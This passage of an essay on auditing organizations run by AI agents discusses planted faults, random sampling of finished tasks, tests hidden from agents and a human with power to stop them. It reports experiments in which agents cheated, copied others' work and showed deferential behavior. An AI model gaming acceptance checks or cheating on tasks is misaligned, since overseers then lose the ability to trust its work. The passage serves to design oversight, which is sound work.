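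Planting a fault in a live organization could also do damage. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Over the next rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Running the exercise in a copy of the organization would be safer, but the copy has to look real enough that the agents don't recognize it as a copy.

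Every flag should also lead to a test that was not already in the audit program. The form could have one column for the suspected scheme and another for the new test, and software could confirm from the logs that somebody ran it. If the flag is that agents can approve their own refunds, the new test might match each refund to a customer's complaint instead of sampling more refund records. Naming the scheme matters because auditors who were only told to be unconventional changed their tests whether or not the risk called for it. The European code's scenarios could serve this purpose if each one led to a test.

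This rule gives checkers a reason not to raise a flag, because raising one triggers an extra test. A compulsory consultation gives auditors the same reason to rate a risk as moderate. The planted faults offer some protection, since the organization will notice if its checkers stop flagging them.

Some checks should be unannounced. If reviewers examine a random 5% of finished tasks and an agent has cheated on 100 of them, the sample will almost certainly include at least one cheat. If the agent has cheated on only ten, the chance is 40%, so reviewers would need to sample dangerous kinds of task more heavily. Vaid advises labeling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. A board committee that meets on a published date can review what the checkers found, but it shouldn't be the only check.

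Finally, a named person should have to act on the flags. The evidence for this is indirect, because the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment was an AI agent. The arrangement worked by giving that agent both the duty to check the whole system and the power to change any part of it. A person in this role would need the power to stop agents and reverse approvals. In Vaid's experiments, adding one line about an audit that had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

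A person works more slowly than an agent, but a board or a court can hold a person responsible. People also face the pressures seen in auditing, where a lead partner may be unwilling to upset an important client. Under the American accord, each company hires its own external auditor, so that auditor may face the same temptation. The person who acts on the flags would be better placed to resist such pressure if the product's managers didn't decide their pay or whether they kept the job.

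### Why keep a checklist at all

The best argument for a checklist is that unguided searches miss obvious things. Investigators using chat alone found the deferential behavior in only 17 of 64 runs, and a standard inspection more than doubled that number. Few people have seen an AI-run organization go wrong, so most checkers are like a junior auditor who has never seen a fraud, and a checklist at least lets them use what others have learned.

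The experiments also give some direct support. In Wood's study, auditors with a questionnaire appeared to distinguish a risky company from a safe one better than auditors without one. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety document described what could go wrong, though not as a checklist, and teams that had it caught more sepsis cases. Teams with both a document and a safety lead did best.

A common list is useful to outsiders too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the European code's safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". If every developer has to report on the same items, a regulator can see which ones a company has never tested, and a company can't quietly drop an item because it is expensive to check. Without a list, each company decides what to look for, and careless companies will check the least.

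A checklist meant as a minimum does harm when people treat it as complete. To prevent this, checkers could search freely before they open the list, as audit teams do when members write down their own ideas before a meeting. The organization could also report the test used to reach each answer and leave out the total number of ticks, so that readers don't mistake many "no" answers for low risk.

The list also has to keep up with new kinds of failure. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. If a new kind of failure appeared three months after a review, the official list could omit it for 21 months, so companies would have to add their own rows in the meantime.
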